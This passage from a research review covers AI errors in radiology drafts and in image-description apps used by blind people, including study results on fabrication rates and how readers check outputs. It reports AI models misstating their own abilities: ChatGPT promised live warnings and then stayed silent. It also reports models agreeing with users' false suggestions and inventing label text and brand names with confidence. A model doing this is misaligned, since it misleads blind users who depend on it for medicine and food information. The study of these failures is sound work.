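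Heatmaps roughly halved the rate at which readers followed wrong advice, but hospitals may not see the same benefit. Readers always saw the heatmaps last, when they had the most practice with the task. Also, if the team altered only the category, the heatmap still showed what the model had found, so it could contradict the false advice. When a model itself makes a mistake, its category and heatmap come from the same faulty analysis and are likely to agree.

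The 36.1% also reflects more than the influence of the AI's suggestions. When reading alone, the radiologists made errors on about 14% of the cases with unaltered advice, so some would probably have chosen the wrong category without any suggestion.

Other experiments are less encouraging about heatmaps. Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, showed 94 radiographers and students heatmaps and AI diagnoses for X-rays of arms and hands. The model was right on only 12 of the 21 examinations. Its feedback generally improved accuracy, but not when the model was wrong. Dratsch and colleagues' simulated system also displayed a heatmap, and most of their readers still got the misleading cases wrong.

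A heatmap shows where a model found its evidence but not why it drew its conclusion. In AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, Pesapane warns that this can make a wrong assessment more convincing, and that a confident algorithm can "make an error more persuasive".

### From marks to sentences

A radiologist can check a mark in a second or two because it points to one place. A draft report contains many statements, and some take longer to check than others. To check "small left pneumothorax", the radiologist looks at the edge of the left lung, but checking "the effusion is unchanged" requires a comparison with an earlier X-ray. Sánchez similarly points out that checking a marked region takes little effort, while checking a diagnosis can take much the same reasoning as reaching one.

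Drafts may also make radiologists more likely to overlook a real finding. When software places no mark on an image, the radiologist still has to decide what that means, but a draft that reads "no pleural effusion" already states a conclusion. It is an open question whether radiologists miss more findings with such a draft than with a missing mark. Sánchez's related concern, that fluent language conveys more confidence than the model's output deserves, is also unresolved.

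An experiment by Jiyoung Song and colleagues, reported in AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration*, comes closest to testing that concern. Ten readers diagnosed 100 chest cases with suggestions and written explanations from OpenAI's models. These came either from GPT-5, which worked from radiologists' descriptions and was right 76% of the time, or from the older GPT-4o, which worked from the images and was right 27% of the time.

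Better explanations made readers more likely to accept the AI's diagnosis, whether it was right or wrong. A higher rating for explanation quality was associated with 1.71 times the odds of accepting a wrong diagnosis. If readers would otherwise have accepted 30% of wrong diagnoses, that would raise the share to about 42%. In one case, the model misidentified a tumour on a woman's chest wall but described the scan persuasively, and four of the five readers accepted its diagnosis. Expertise roughly halved the odds of accepting a wrong diagnosis.

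The association doesn't prove that good writing misled the readers, because Song and colleagues rated the explanations the models produced and did not assign good and bad ones at random. A model may write its most convincing wrong explanations about cases where the wrong diagnosis really is plausible.

Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) randomised the AI's advice in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*. Twenty radiology residents read 15 invented breast cases, each with a correct description of the imaging findings followed by an AI's estimate of the cancer risk. Early-stage residents chose the right next step in 77.3% of cases when the estimate was right and 45.3% when it was wrong. For cancers, their share of right choices fell from 92.0% to 48.0%. Advanced residents' results hardly changed, at 90.7% and 89.3%.

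These residents had the correct findings in writing and didn't have to interpret an image. Even so, the junior residents often accepted a percentage and a short interpretation that contradicted those findings. The advanced residents did well, but they may not do as well with draft reports, because it is easier to notice that an estimate doesn't fit a written description than that a sentence doesn't fit an X-ray.

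Errors in AI advice can still mislead doctors who have been taught about AI. Sánchez describes a randomised trial with 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. One group saw a language model's advice on six written cases, with serious errors planted in three. They reasoned less accurately than those who saw the unaltered advice. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may still have reduced the effect.

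### Experiments with whole drafts

In *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting*, Acosta, Dogra and colleagues (2024) planted errors in complete draft reports. One fully qualified radiologist and two residents reported on 20 chest CT scans, starting from a draft for half of the scans and from a standard template for the rest. The template described a normal scan, with statements such as "No pleural effusion", and the readers changed whatever did not fit. The researchers used GPT-4 to write the drafts from the original radiologists' reports, then had it add one to three errors, including false findings and missed findings, to half of the drafts. An independent radiologist counted the serious errors in the signed reports.

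Median reporting time fell from 573 seconds with the template to 435 with a draft. Signed reports averaged 0.27 serious errors with a draft and 0.38 without, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Those averages amount to about 8 errors in 30 reports and 11 errors in 29. A rough calculation that treats every error as independent gives a range from about 70% fewer errors with drafts to about 75% more. The true uncertainty is larger because the reports came from only three people, and one careful reader could hide a problem that would affect many other radiologists. The three did respond differently. One reader's average time fell from 717 to 398 seconds, while another's rose from 947 to 1,015.

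Even fewer drafts, about 15, contained planted errors. If radiologists left a serious error in one of every five of these drafts, the expected total would be only three such errors, which could easily be lost in the random variation among the other reports.

The design may also have favoured the drafts. Apart from the planted errors, they contained the findings of the radiologist who had originally reported the scan, so readers could pick up findings they would otherwise have missed. A reader could accept a fabrication and still finish with fewer errors overall. Acosta and colleagues counted all serious errors together and did not report how many of the planted ones readers left in. Their software also highlighted every abnormal finding in the draft, true or false, which would have drawn attention to any fabrication. Four of the seven authors work part-time for a2z Radiology AI, a company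 that one of them co-founded.

#### Drafts without planted errors

Studies that used real models' output mostly found drafts helped. In AuntMinnie's *Generative AI model validated in chest x-ray study*, five radiologists read 758 chest X-rays without drafts and then with drafts from AIRead, the commercial model from the Seoul comparison. Average reading time fell from 34.2 to 19.8 seconds. In a subset of 258 X-rays, the radiologists' sensitivity for abnormalities of the pleura, the lining of the lungs, rose from 77.7% to 87.4%. Their sensitivity for a widened mediastinum, the space between the lungs, rose from 84.3% to 90.8%.

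These gains show that the drafts reminded readers of real findings, but not how often readers accepted false ones, which would affect specificity. A draft can strongly shape a report. On one X-ray, three of the five radiologists had described a nodule when working alone. After seeing a draft that mentioned "granulomatous calcifications", which are small, usually harmless scars, four of the five used that term. The draft spared the patient some worry if it was right, but misled those four radiologists if it was wrong.

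*A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a prospective study with 296 patients at three Chinese hospitals. Two junior radiologists reported on each patient, one with an AI draft and one without, and a senior radiologist finalised the report. Experts gave the assisted reports a higher average quality score (4.36 compared with 4.12), and the junior radiologists finished them 18.3% faster. A score for the whole report can rise even if a few fabrications remain, because better coverage of real findings may outweigh them.

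Readers can also trust a model too little. In *Effect of Reporting Mode and Clinical Experience on Radiologists' Gaze*, Khoobi, von der Stueck and colleagues (2025) gave eight residents and medical students in Aachen a report form in which an AI had already graded each finding. The readers' agreement with an expert panel was 0.71 with the prefilled form and 0.60 with a blank one, where 1 is perfect agreement. The AI alone scored 0.81, so on balance the readers' changes made its answers worse.

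The team had told these readers that the AI was a work in progress and could make mistakes, whereas the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues began by building readers' trust in the AI. The readers were about a third faster with the prefilled form than with the blank one but did not spend significantly less time looking at the X-ray, so a faster reading is not necessarily less careful.

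Trust can grow with use, however. Radiology Business' *Radiologists see significant reduction in reading times with AI-generated reports* describes another experiment, in which five radiologists read 756 chest X-rays with AI-drafted reports. During the experiment, the share of drafts they approved without changes rose from 54.6% to 60.2%, and their reading time fell by about a quarter. They may have learned which sentences they could rely on or started checking less.

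### An estimate per 1,000 reports

If a share $f$ of drafts contains a fabrication and radiologists sign a share $a$ of those drafts without removing it, then

$$\text{reports signed with a fabrication, per 1,000} = 1{,}000 \times f \times a.$$

The table is illustrative, because nobody has measured $a$ for real drafts. For comparison, Pesapane and colleagues' readers followed wrong advice about 18% of the time with heatmaps and 36% without. Readers in the Dratsch experiment gave a wrong rating in about 73% of the misleading cases. A fabrication rate of 10% is close to the published figure for one specialised chest X-ray model.

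| Drafts with a fabrication | 5% accepted | 20% accepted | 35% accepted | 75% accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1 | 4 | 7 | 15 |
| 10% | 5 | 20 | 35 | 75 |
| 30% | 15 | 60 | 105 | 225 |

Halving either share halves the result, so in this calculation a better model can help as much as a more careful reader. The results range from 1 to 225, and current evidence can't narrow that range much. The blinded review at Northwestern by Huang and colleagues detected no loss of accuracy, but it was too small to rule out many of the values in the table.

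The table assumes one fabrication per faulty draft. If each faulty draft instead contains three, and radiologists miss each one 20% of the time, the chance that they miss at least one is $1-0.8^3$, or about 49%. With fabrications in 10% of drafts, 49 reports per 1,000 would go out with a false finding, up from 20 with one fabrication per draft. This calculation assumes that missing one fabrication doesn't affect the chance of missing another. But a radiologist who notices one false sentence will probably check the others more carefully, so the real figure should be lower.

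The result also doesn't measure how many extra false findings AI causes, because radiologists write some false findings without any help and might have made the same mistake about some of the images that mislead a model. To measure that, a hospital would need to compare signed reports written with and without AI drafts.

### Rare errors in routine work

Some features of the experiments probably make readers look more trusting than they would be at work. A wrong answer in a study harms nobody, and readers don't sign their names to it. Dratsch and colleagues deliberately built up trust beforehand, and Kim and colleagues told readers to look at the AI's marks before the original scan. Researchers also choose or create plausible errors. Real models make some implausible ones, such as the breathing tube that Lingshu described in a patient who had none, and a radiologist should catch most of those.

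Sánchez points out that the error rate in the Dratsch experiment, 12 cases in 40, far exceeds that of systems in clinical use, which is a good reason not to apply the total number of mistakes to a hospital. But radiologists in practice might still accept at least as large a share of the errors, because frequent errors put people on guard, and a radiologist who has just signed 50 accurate drafts has had no such warning. In Rainey and colleagues' study, participants trusted their unreliable model less at the end than at the beginning.

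Studies of visual search give another reason to expect rare errors to be harder to catch. People miss more targets when the targets are rare, as the Harvard researcher Wolfe noted in Diagnostic Imaging (2025) when discussing breast screening. The same may apply to looking for false sentences in a draft, although that is a different task. In an editorial quoted by Hall, the Vienna radiologist Paola Clauser warns that even experienced readers used to a good AI system may overlook a change in its performance after a software update.

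Improving the model may therefore help less than the formula predicts. If a new version cut the share of drafts containing a fabrication from 10% to 2%, and radiologists still accepted 20% of those drafts uncorrected, the number of signed reports with a fabrication would fall from 20 to 4 per 1,000. But if radiologists accepted 50% because errors had become rare, the number would fall only to 10.

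## What do description tools tell blind users that is not there?

*Beyond Visual Perception* reprints a typical exchange that a user of the description app Be My AI posted on X. Given a photograph of a frying pan, the app described three eggs with the whites separated and one yolk broken. The user asked whether there were any shells in the eggs, and the app replied that there was a small piece near the bottom left of the broken yolk.

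The first description was accurate but left out the one thing the cook needed to know. Users can ask follow-up questions to get missing details, but each question gives the model another chance to state something false.

### From captions to conversation

OpenAI's 2023 system card for GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that accepts images, discussed Be My AI's errors and a pilot with Be My Eyes, the company behind the tool. Older apps gave users a caption and could not answer questions about it. *Investigating Use Cases of AI-Powered Scene Description Applications* (2024) reports a two-week diary study in which 16 blind and low-vision people used one of these apps. *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information*, a later study by the same group, reports that only 101 of the 316 captions in the diary study (32%) matched how a person would describe the scene.

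For the later study, the group built an app called VisionPal on OpenAI's GPT-4o. They found nothing false in 505 of its first descriptions (91.8%). The two scores are not quite comparable, because descriptions had to match a human's in the earlier study but only had to be free of false details in the later one. Still, the gap is too wide to be explained by the scoring alone.

In December 2024, OpenAI added live video to ChatGPT's voice mode, which lets users talk to the model while the camera runs.

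### Invented details that users noticed

Four of the 14 Be My AI users interviewed for *Beyond Visual Perception* had caught the app inventing details. One was the woman who searched for an object behind her that did not exist. Another was told about objects beside her dogs at home, but she knew the room well enough to tell that they weren't there. Both women discovered the fabrications only because they could check by other means.

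Other complaints were about how the app described people. It misread a woman with a hidden ponytail as having short hair and got her gender wrong. It called someone "an old woman" because of grey hair. It also overestimated the age of one user's daughter by a year.

The researchers supplemented the interviews with 50 of the app's descriptions. Four participants supplied 22 of these, and the other 28 came from social media and blogs between September 2023 and March 2024. Only 27 of the 50 came with the original photograph, so nobody can check the other 23. The researchers sorted the descriptions by theme and did not score them for errors. An error rate would have meant little because people had chosen which descriptions to share.

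The study therefore does not measure an error rate. Four of the 14 users had noticed a made-up detail, and the other ten may have believed some.

### How often the answers were false

The VisionPal study counted the app's errors. Twenty blind and low-vision people used the app for two weeks between October and December 2024. It described each photograph in one sentence and then took questions. Participants submitted 551 entries and asked questions in 375 of them. The researchers judged that the photographs contained enough information to answer 549 of the questions, and compared the app's replies with the images.

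| Reply | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 311 | 56.6% |
| Incomplete, but nothing false | 35 | 6.4% |
| Partly false | 43 | 7.8% |
| Entirely false | 79 | 14.4% |
| Declined to answer | 59 | 10.8% |
| Ignored the question or failed technically | 22 | 4.0% |

The app's reply contained something false in 122 cases (22.2%). Excluding refusals and failures, about 26% of answers were at least partly false. Questions about text and graphics produced the most errors. The app answered 118 of the 156 such questions, and 54 of those answers (46%) contained false information.

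The count doesn't separate fabrications from misreadings, because the study defines a hallucination as any information without matching visual evidence. Its examples are mostly misreadings, such as wrong cooking times, an incorrect address and a confusion between 100 mg and 200 mg on a medicine label. In one clear fabrication, the app told a man trying to change the ink in his office printer about built-in braille markings. He recognised the claim as false.

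Participants also asked 77 questions that could not be answered from the photographs, for example because the image was too blurred or the relevant object was out of view. The 22.2% excludes these questions, although they are the ones to which a model is most likely to fabricate answers.

Much of the reason the answers were so much worse than the first descriptions is simple. A one-sentence description can be limited to whatever is large and clear, but users choose what to ask about in follow-up questions, and they often ask about small print. The app was right about visual features such as colour 77.1% of the time, but right about text only 41% of the time, even counting incomplete answers. *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information* suggests that training on human ratings rewards answers that seem helpful over honest expressions of doubt, and this may also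 contribute to the gap.

These rates may not apply to other users or to today's apps. All 20 participants already used description tools, and each contributed between 5 and 62 entries. The researchers had asked them not to base critical decisions on the app. GPT-4o is also well behind current models, which may read small print better.

Users' ratings are a poor substitute for counting false answers, because a user who doesn't discover that an answer is false can still give it the top rating. Participants rated their trust in the app's information at 3.76 out of 5 on average, and their satisfaction at 4.13. Low ratings typically came from people who had discovered a mistake, such as the passenger who boarded a plane with the wrong seat number.

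### When the camera keeps running

Live video could, in principle, solve the problem of a photograph that misses the important thing. In *Probing the Gaps in ChatGPT Live Video Chat for Real-World Assistance*, Chang, Natalie and colleagues (2025) tested ChatGPT's live video chat with eight blind and low-vision people on nine tasks, ranging from telling spice bottles apart to finding a lift. Two researchers accompanied each participant and recorded the sessions so they could compare ChatGPT's statements with what was in the camera's view. They looked for patterns and did not calculate an error rate.

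ChatGPT did well when the scene was still and the answer was in view. It picked out the chocolate bar with the most cocoa of three. It also told a man how to tilt a label to reduce the glare, then read it to him. But its directions were mostly inaccurate or unclear. It told one woman there was a staircase behind her, although her camera was pointing forward and the recording showed no staircase there.

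ChatGPT also made false claims about its own abilities. Participants wanted a running commentary, and most asked whether ChatGPT could give one. It told them it could. One man asked it to speak up when it could read the label on a bottle he was turning. It said it would, then stayed silent through a full rotation, so he concluded that it couldn't read the label. Another participant panned his camera around the room after being told something similar and heard nothing more.

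If a tool agrees to warn a blind user about obstacles, the user can take its silence as a claim that the path is clear. One participant asked ChatGPT to warn her of obstacles while she walked. Other participants learned to keep asking, and one woman repeated "Do you see the umbrella?" 18 times before she found it.

Chang and colleagues also found that ChatGPT tended to agree with users and sometimes confirmed false claims. Leading questions have a similar effect on radiology models.

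### Blurred, cropped and rotated photographs

*It's trained by non-disabled people* surveyed 86 blind and low-vision people. About two thirds of those who answered the question said taking a good photograph was the hardest part of getting a description. Most needed two or three attempts per product.

To measure how much photo quality matters, the researchers took 1,859 pictures of household products from VizWiz, a public collection of photographs by blind people. They included flawed pictures only if most of the sighted workers who saw them could still write a caption. Four models captioned each picture, and the researchers checked the captions by hand. A correct caption had to give the product's type, brand and variety.

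| Problem with the photograph | Photographs | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 3.2 90B | Molmo 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 729 | 98.5% | 95.7% | 86.1% | 86.8% |
| Rotation only | 55 | 89.1% | 87.3% | 70.9% | 34.5% |
| Framing only | 250 | 83.6% | 76.4% | 55.6% | 49.6% |
| Blur only | 143 | 78.3% | 79.0% | 49.7% | 51.7% |
| Blur, framing and rotation | 132 | 63.6% | 65.2% | 27.3% | 15.9% |
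| All flawed photographs | 1,130 | 74.9% | 71.7% | 44.1% | 36.1% |

The paper also reports these effects as odds, which can make them sound more alarming than they are. Blur cut GPT-4.1's odds of a correct caption by 93.8%, from about 61 to 1 on a photograph with no problems to nearly 4 to 1, or about 79% correct.

Blur tends to make small print unreadable first, so a model may still read a large brand name but miss the flavour or variety. Rotation also makes small print harder to read, and Molmo performed especially badly on rotated images. Poor framing cuts words off, and the model has to fill in the rest. GPT-4.1 and Gemini correctly completed the visible fragments "Tid" and "DS" as Tide Pods, a laundry detergent. But when the brand name on a carton of Sprite Zero was out of view, GPT-4.1 named Dr Pepper and the other three models named Pepsi.

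The language prior filled in the missing words in both the right and the wrong answers, and the captions did not mark the brand names as guesses. A small camera movement can change the result. All four models failed to identify a blurred, rotated box of the cough medicine Mucinex when half of the "M" was out of frame, but three identified it in a second photograph that showed the whole letter.

#### What counted as an error

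GPT-4.1 failed on about a quarter of the flawed photographs, but that is not a fabrication rate, because the study counts each faulty caption as one error, whether it omits, misreads or fabricates something. Llama's caption for a box of Chewy Lemonhead & Friends sweets counted as wrong partly because it omitted "chewy". Gemini's caption for a blurred can of kidney beans misread the can as Dole strawberries in syrup, and made up words about strawberries that it quoted as if from the label.

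The instruction to avoid vague language may have encouraged the models to guess. Answering "a can, possibly of beans" would have been more honest than naming strawberries, but it would also have counted as wrong.

The survey's respondents rated how often they met each type of error in product descriptions, from 1 (never) to 6 (very frequently). They rated missing critical information as the most frequent (3.82 on average), followed by partly correct descriptions (3.32), extra incorrect details (3.01) and completely made-up descriptions (2.66). These ratings may understate how often tools invent details, because people can rate only the errors they notice. Someone who wants the colour of a lipstick knows at once if the description leaves it out, but may never discover that a plausible detail was invented.

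### Other languages and unanswerable questions

Most of this evidence comes from English speakers. In *Evaluating Multimodal Language Models as Visual Assistants for Visually Impaired Users* (2025), Karamolegkou, Nikandrou and colleagues translated 500 VizWiz questions and their answers into 34 other languages and tested nine small open models on the English and translated versions. The models' accuracy ranged from 40.2% to 75.6% in English, while their averages across the other languages ranged from 16.9% to 44.9%. PaliGemma, the most accurate model in English, was the least accurate across the other languages.

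Much of that drop has causes other than fabrication. Models often replied in English to a question in another language, which would not match the translated answer. In one example, a model correctly read a book's title as "dog years" when asked in English, but replied that the question could not be answered when asked in Greek. Checks in seven languages also found errors in about 16% of the translated questions and answers, many of them in brand names. The test shows that people who ask in other languages get less help, but it does not show that they hear more fabrications.

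The same team tested seven models on videos filmed by blind and low-vision people. A third of the 882 questions were about things the video did not show. One video had no readable parcel, but when asked what was written on the parcel, a model answered "Amazon". The models scored 7.7% to 17.7% on these questions, compared with 56.0% to 78.2% on questions about the colour, shape or number of objects that were there.

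These scores probably understate how well the models did. The only reference answer was that the video did not contain enough information, even for questions such as "Is there an X in the image?" A model that correctly answered "no" could therefore lose marks. Another language model graded the answers and could give partial credit, so a score of 17.7% doesn't mean the model abstained 17.7% of the time.

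When the researchers told the models to reply "Not enough information" where appropriate, all of them improved on the unanswerable questions, but most still scored 50% or less. MiniCPM-V-2.6 and Phi-3.5 improved much more than the others, but also began to give that reply to questions that could be answered from the video.

Anders Søgaard, one of the researchers, says in *When AI sounds certain, blind users have to trust it* (Hildebrandt, 2026) that "the most difficult questions receive the most confident answers". This may well be true, but the video test measured whether answers were right, not how confident they sounded. It also tested small models from 2024 or earlier, while the main description apps use larger commercial models.

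VisionPal, which used a commercial model, declined 59 questions that could be answered from the photographs, often because the text looked private or the question concerned a person's identity. *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information* reports that when text was unreadable, the app gave confident-sounding answers instead of declining. Its refusals were also inconsistent, as it read out one man's letter about his salary but refused to read another man's mail. A user who hears frequent refusals might reasonably assume that the app also refuses when it can't interpret a photograph reliably, and so trust its answers too much.

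### What the errors can lead to

The table sorts documented cases by the kind of situation.

| Situation | What the tool got wrong | Type | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Gave a different name from the one on the packet | Misreading | *It's trained by non-disabled people* |
| Medicine | Gave the wrong dose | Misreading | *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information* |
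| Food | Called canned pears peaches | Misreading | *It's trained by non-disabled people* |
| Food | Reported no visible mould on mouldy cheese | Omission | *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information* |
| Getting around | Reported a staircase that was not there | Fabrication | Chang and colleagues |
| Appearance | Named the wrong variety of lotion | Misreading | *It's trained by non-disabled people* |
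| Social scenes | Took a hidden ponytail for short hair | Misreading | *Beyond Visual Perception* |

Most of the potentially dangerous cases are misreadings. When a tool misreads the label on a packet the user is holding, the user can't detect the mistake by touch. An invented object in the living room is startling but usually harmless.

**Medicine.** In the survey, 39 of the 86 respondents said they would mostly or almost always rely on AI alone to read a medication label. One respondent became suspicious only because a prescription was taking far too long to finish, and called the pharmacy. *It's trained by non-disabled people* cites an earlier analysis of 265 pictures of medicine packaging from VizWiz, in which only 46% were legible. Neither large count shows how often doses are misread, because VisionPal's figures group doses with other text and the captioning study checked only the product,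 brand and variety.

**Food.** The woman who was told her pears were peaches has a husband who is very allergic to peaches. This mistake would have led him to avoid a food he could eat, but the reverse could have put him in danger. A VisionPal user asked directly whether his cheese had blue mould, and the app told him there was none, but a friend nearby could see it. Wrong cooking times and temperatures are less dramatic, but they matter for meat.

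The evidence is thinnest on street crossings, where an error could be most dangerous. One VisionPal user tried the app on a crossing light, but a single trial can't establish whether it is safe to rely on. Neither of Chang and colleagues' outdoor tasks, finding a sheltered bench and describing a pick-up point for a driver, involved crossing a road. Be My AI users reported omissions more than inventions. One complained that the app would mention stairs ahead but not how far away they were or whether they went up or down. Several stressed that no app replaces a cane, a guide dog or training in getting around safely.

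**Appearance.** People use these tools to match clothes, check make-up and choose a tie. The woman with the wrong lotion learned of the mistake when someone told her it had left a white cast on her skin. Naming the wrong colour or product is a misreading, but whether an outfit works is a matter of taste, so no photograph can prove the answer false. The wording of the question also affects the tool's answer, as in Chen and colleagues' example of the two garments. Some Be My AI users accepted the app's style advice, while others wanted a sighted person's opinion. None of these studies measured how often the tools' advice matched what sighted people would have said.

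**Social scenes.** Be My AI often ends a description with a comment on mood. It told one user that her cat looked "peaceful and happy and rested". The VisionPal researchers use a question about a cat's emotions as their example of something a photograph can't answer. By that standard, many of Be My AI's comments on mood would be ungrounded. Users disagree about whether they want such comments. One woman asked for only the facts, while another liked having the interpretation as long as she could change it. Mistakes about gender or age can embarrass a user who repeats them, but refusing to describe people withholds something that sighted people learn at a glance.

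None of these studies includes an app maker's own error rates or a systematic record of harm. Outside researchers can't easily work out the error rates because commercial apps such as Be My AI don't let them collect usage data, which is why the VisionPal team built its own app. The cases above come mostly from people who discovered a mistake, often before it hurt anyone, and later described it to a researcher. They would not include someone who took the wrong tablet and never learned why.

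## How do blind users check a description they cannot see?

Blind users check descriptions by touching and listening, comparing them with what they already know, taking more photographs, trying other apps and asking sighted people. The fullest accounts come from two interview studies. Alharbi, Lor and colleagues (2024), in *Misfitting With AI*, interviewed 26 people in autumn 2023, and Adnin and Das (2024), in *I look at it as the king of knowledge*, interviewed 19 in early 2024. All 26 people in the first study used Seeing AI but only seven used Be My AI, so many of that study's examples concern older software that reads text or names objects.

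| Check | Can expose | Often misses | Main costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Touch, sound or smell | Wrong object, shape or material | Print, and anything out of reach | A few seconds |
| What the user already knows | Claims that make no sense | Plausible errors | Little time, but needs familiarity |
| Another photograph | Errors due to blur, glare or cropping | Errors that the model repeats | Several minutes |
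| Another app or device | Errors specific to one tool | Errors that both tools make | Time, and a second company may receive the photograph |
| A sighted person | Almost any error, including omissions | Errors that the person also makes | A wait, a favour or a fee, and some privacy |

### How the checks work in practice

Blind users can check some descriptions with their other senses, but not the dose on a label. One participant in Alharbi and colleagues' study shakes cans to tell beans from tomatoes. When an app described a pack of corn on the cob as an ice pop or an ice cream bar, another participant could feel the cellophane around it. Smell could similarly reveal that an app has mistaken a cleaning product for shampoo.

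Blind users can use prior knowledge to catch errors that make no sense. Users of text readers know that a web address read aloud as "dot corn" really ends in "dot com". One man rejected Be My AI's description of the bottles in his regular bar because it named brands the bar didn't sell. But prior knowledge doesn't help users catch plausible errors. The app Seeing AI, for example, read "10/01" on a work document as a deadline of October 1st, but the real date was January 10th.

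Prior knowledge can also make people doubt a true description. A school employee didn't believe Be My AI when it described a vending machine in the staff room, because they had never come across one in a school. A colleague confirmed that it was there.

Taking another photograph mainly fixes problems with the first one. *Say It My Way* (Zamiri Zeraati, Cao and colleagues, 2026) studied 11 blind people who used Be My AI in a laboratory session and then for ten days in daily life. When a photograph lacked the information a participant needed or contained unreadable text, sending more photographs solved the problem in 66% of cases. One of the six people interviewed for *Explainable AI for Blind and Low-Vision Users* (Sakib, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) takes three or four pictures from different angles and believes the app if three of the answers are "bottle".

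Asking again about the same photograph takes less effort and sometimes reveals that part of the description was a guess. Adnin and Das gave their participants a picture of a man walking a dog. Be My AI called it a guide dog, although it wore no harness. When one participant asked for proof, the app replied that it had assumed this because the man had a white cane.

An answer that changes when the user questions it is hard to interpret. In Zamiri Zeraati and colleagues' study, Be My AI gave the price of a dog bed as $699.90. The user asked whether it was $69.99, and the app agreed. The second price was correct, but nobody could tell whether the model had used the image again or simply accepted the user's suggestion. Be My AI does not always change its answer, however. When one of Alharbi and colleagues' participants asked whether the "hiking pole" in a photograph was a white cane, the app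 kept calling it a hiking pole.

Checking with another tool works best when the tool gets its information in a different way. Another person in Sakib and colleagues' study scans the barcode on a can and then checks whether the AI's description matches. The barcode leads to a product database, so blur or an unusual label design won't cause the same error in both. Scanning can't confirm an expiry date, though, and finding the barcode can take minutes. One man used Be My AI to read the extension number on his office phone, then dialled it to check and reached the school counsellor.

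Two image-description apps may disagree. When TapTapSee and Seeing AI described the same room, one mentioned a clock and the other a hat, and the user did not know whether either was there.

A sighted person can check nearly everything, including whether a description left something out. A friend in the room may need only a second, while services such as Aira charge for a trained agent's time. Some blind users don't want a relative or a stranger to read their bank statement. Relatives can also tire of repeated requests. In an early study of picture captions, a woman said her daughter had grown weary of being asked what was in photographs.

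### Deciding whether to check

Blind users do not check every description. Adnin and Das identified four factors that influenced whether their participants checked an answer: the context, the stakes, how easily they could check, and how believable the answer seemed. People were more careful with medical or financial information than with personal uses. Within a context such as cooking, an allergen mattered more than the amount of seasoning.

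These factors fit a simple rule, under which a check is worthwhile when

$$p \times d \times h > c,$$

where $p$ is the chance that the description is wrong, $d$ is the chance that the check would expose the error, $h$ is the harm this would prevent and $c$ is the cost of checking. Suppose that $p$ is 5%, a neighbour would catch nine errors in ten, and visiting the neighbour takes ten minutes. The visit is worthwhile if the error would cost the user more than about 3.7 hours.

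The weak point is $p$, the probability that the description is wrong, because users have to estimate it from how believable the description seems. Someone who puts $p$ at 1% because the description sounds right would skip the visit unless they expected an error to waste more than about 18 hours. Fluent wording makes believability a poor guide. Adnin and Das found that even participants who were sceptical of AI tended to trust Be My AI's image descriptions, partly because the descriptions were so detailed.

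If a check is too difficult, users may skip it even when they have doubts. In Zamiri Zeraati and colleagues' study, a few participants accepted wrong answers about things they could not easily check, such as microwave control panels and washing machine knobs. By contrast, a participant who was told that a bag of salad had expired in February 2024 knew at once that it couldn't be that old.

Blind users also have difficulty checking descriptions of unfamiliar subjects. Dey, Saifuzzaman and Akter (2026) interviewed 19 blind and low-vision people for *More Than Just Access*. One participant caught a measurement error only because they already knew the subject. People often turn to AI because they lack such knowledge, so they are least able to check its answers when they most need them.

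### An experiment with 15 groceries

Interviews can't show how many errors people miss, because the participants don't know about those errors. Hong and Kacorri (2024) measured this directly in *Understanding How Blind Users Handle Object Recognition Errors*. Twelve blind and low-vision people used a phone app at home to identify 15 groceries, including Coca-Cola, Diet Coke, crisps, herbs and two flavours of sparkling water. They heard the list of products beforehand. For each item, they took a photograph, heard the app's label, judged whether it was right, and said how certain they were. They then went through all 15 again.

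The app's labels were right 76% of the time. The table shows the average number of judgements per participant. (The published averages add up to slightly less than 30.)

| | Label was right | Label was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Participant accepted it | 21.8 | 3.7 |
| Participant rejected it | 0.8 | 3.2 |

On average, participants caught 49% of the app's errors. Checking still reduced the share of wrong labels, from nearly a quarter of all labels to about one in seven of those participants accepted. They also rarely rejected a correct label.

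Participants' certainty was of little use in telling correct labels from wrong ones. They were certain or very certain in 90% of the cases where they accepted a correct label and 84% of those where they accepted a wrong one. Eight of the 12 participants disagreed that errors were hard to identify.

With practice, participants became faster but no better at catching errors. Their average time per judgement fell from 6.8 to 4.2 seconds, while the share of errors they caught went from 51% to 46%, which was not a statistically significant change. Many of the errors they caught could be detected by touch, such as confusing diced tomatoes with chicken broth, which sloshes more. One participant noticed a mistake with the sparkling water only when the app named the same flavour for the second can as for the first.

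The 49% figure doesn't apply directly to today's description apps. The software was an older kind of recogniser that gave only a product name or "Don't know". Participants held every object and knew all the possible answers, which should have made errors easier to catch than in a long description of an unfamiliar street. But some products were chosen for their similar packaging, and a description that mentions several details gives the user more to compare. Results also varied widely between participants.

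### Explaining away a wrong caption

MacLeod, Bennett and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Blind People’s Experiences with Computer-Generated Captions of Social Media Images*, found that when a caption didn't fit the situation, people often looked for a way to make it fit instead of concluding that it was wrong. They asked six blind Twitter users to go through 14 tweets with pictures captioned by Microsoft software. Four of the captions were completely wrong. The researchers warned participants that some would be, and the software began captions with hedges such as "I'm not really sure but I think".

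In one tweet, Hillary Clinton rejected the idea that America's best days were behind it. The picture showed her walking on stage, but the caption described a man doing a skateboard trick at night. One participant reconciled the caption with the tweet by supposing that the skateboarder was an older man. Another tweet linked to an article about how Italy treats gay people. Its picture showed two statues of David, but the caption described a person with a tennis racquet. One participant suggested that the tennis player might be gay, and another wanted to read the article to find out how tennis was relevant.

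The participants had noticed the hedges, and some laughed at them, but they still blamed the mismatch on missing details rather than on the caption. General scepticism didn't help much either. One woman said she trusted the captions only 50% and always had her daughter look at a photograph before she shared it. She then said she would probably have shared the Clinton picture, thinking it showed a skateboarder.

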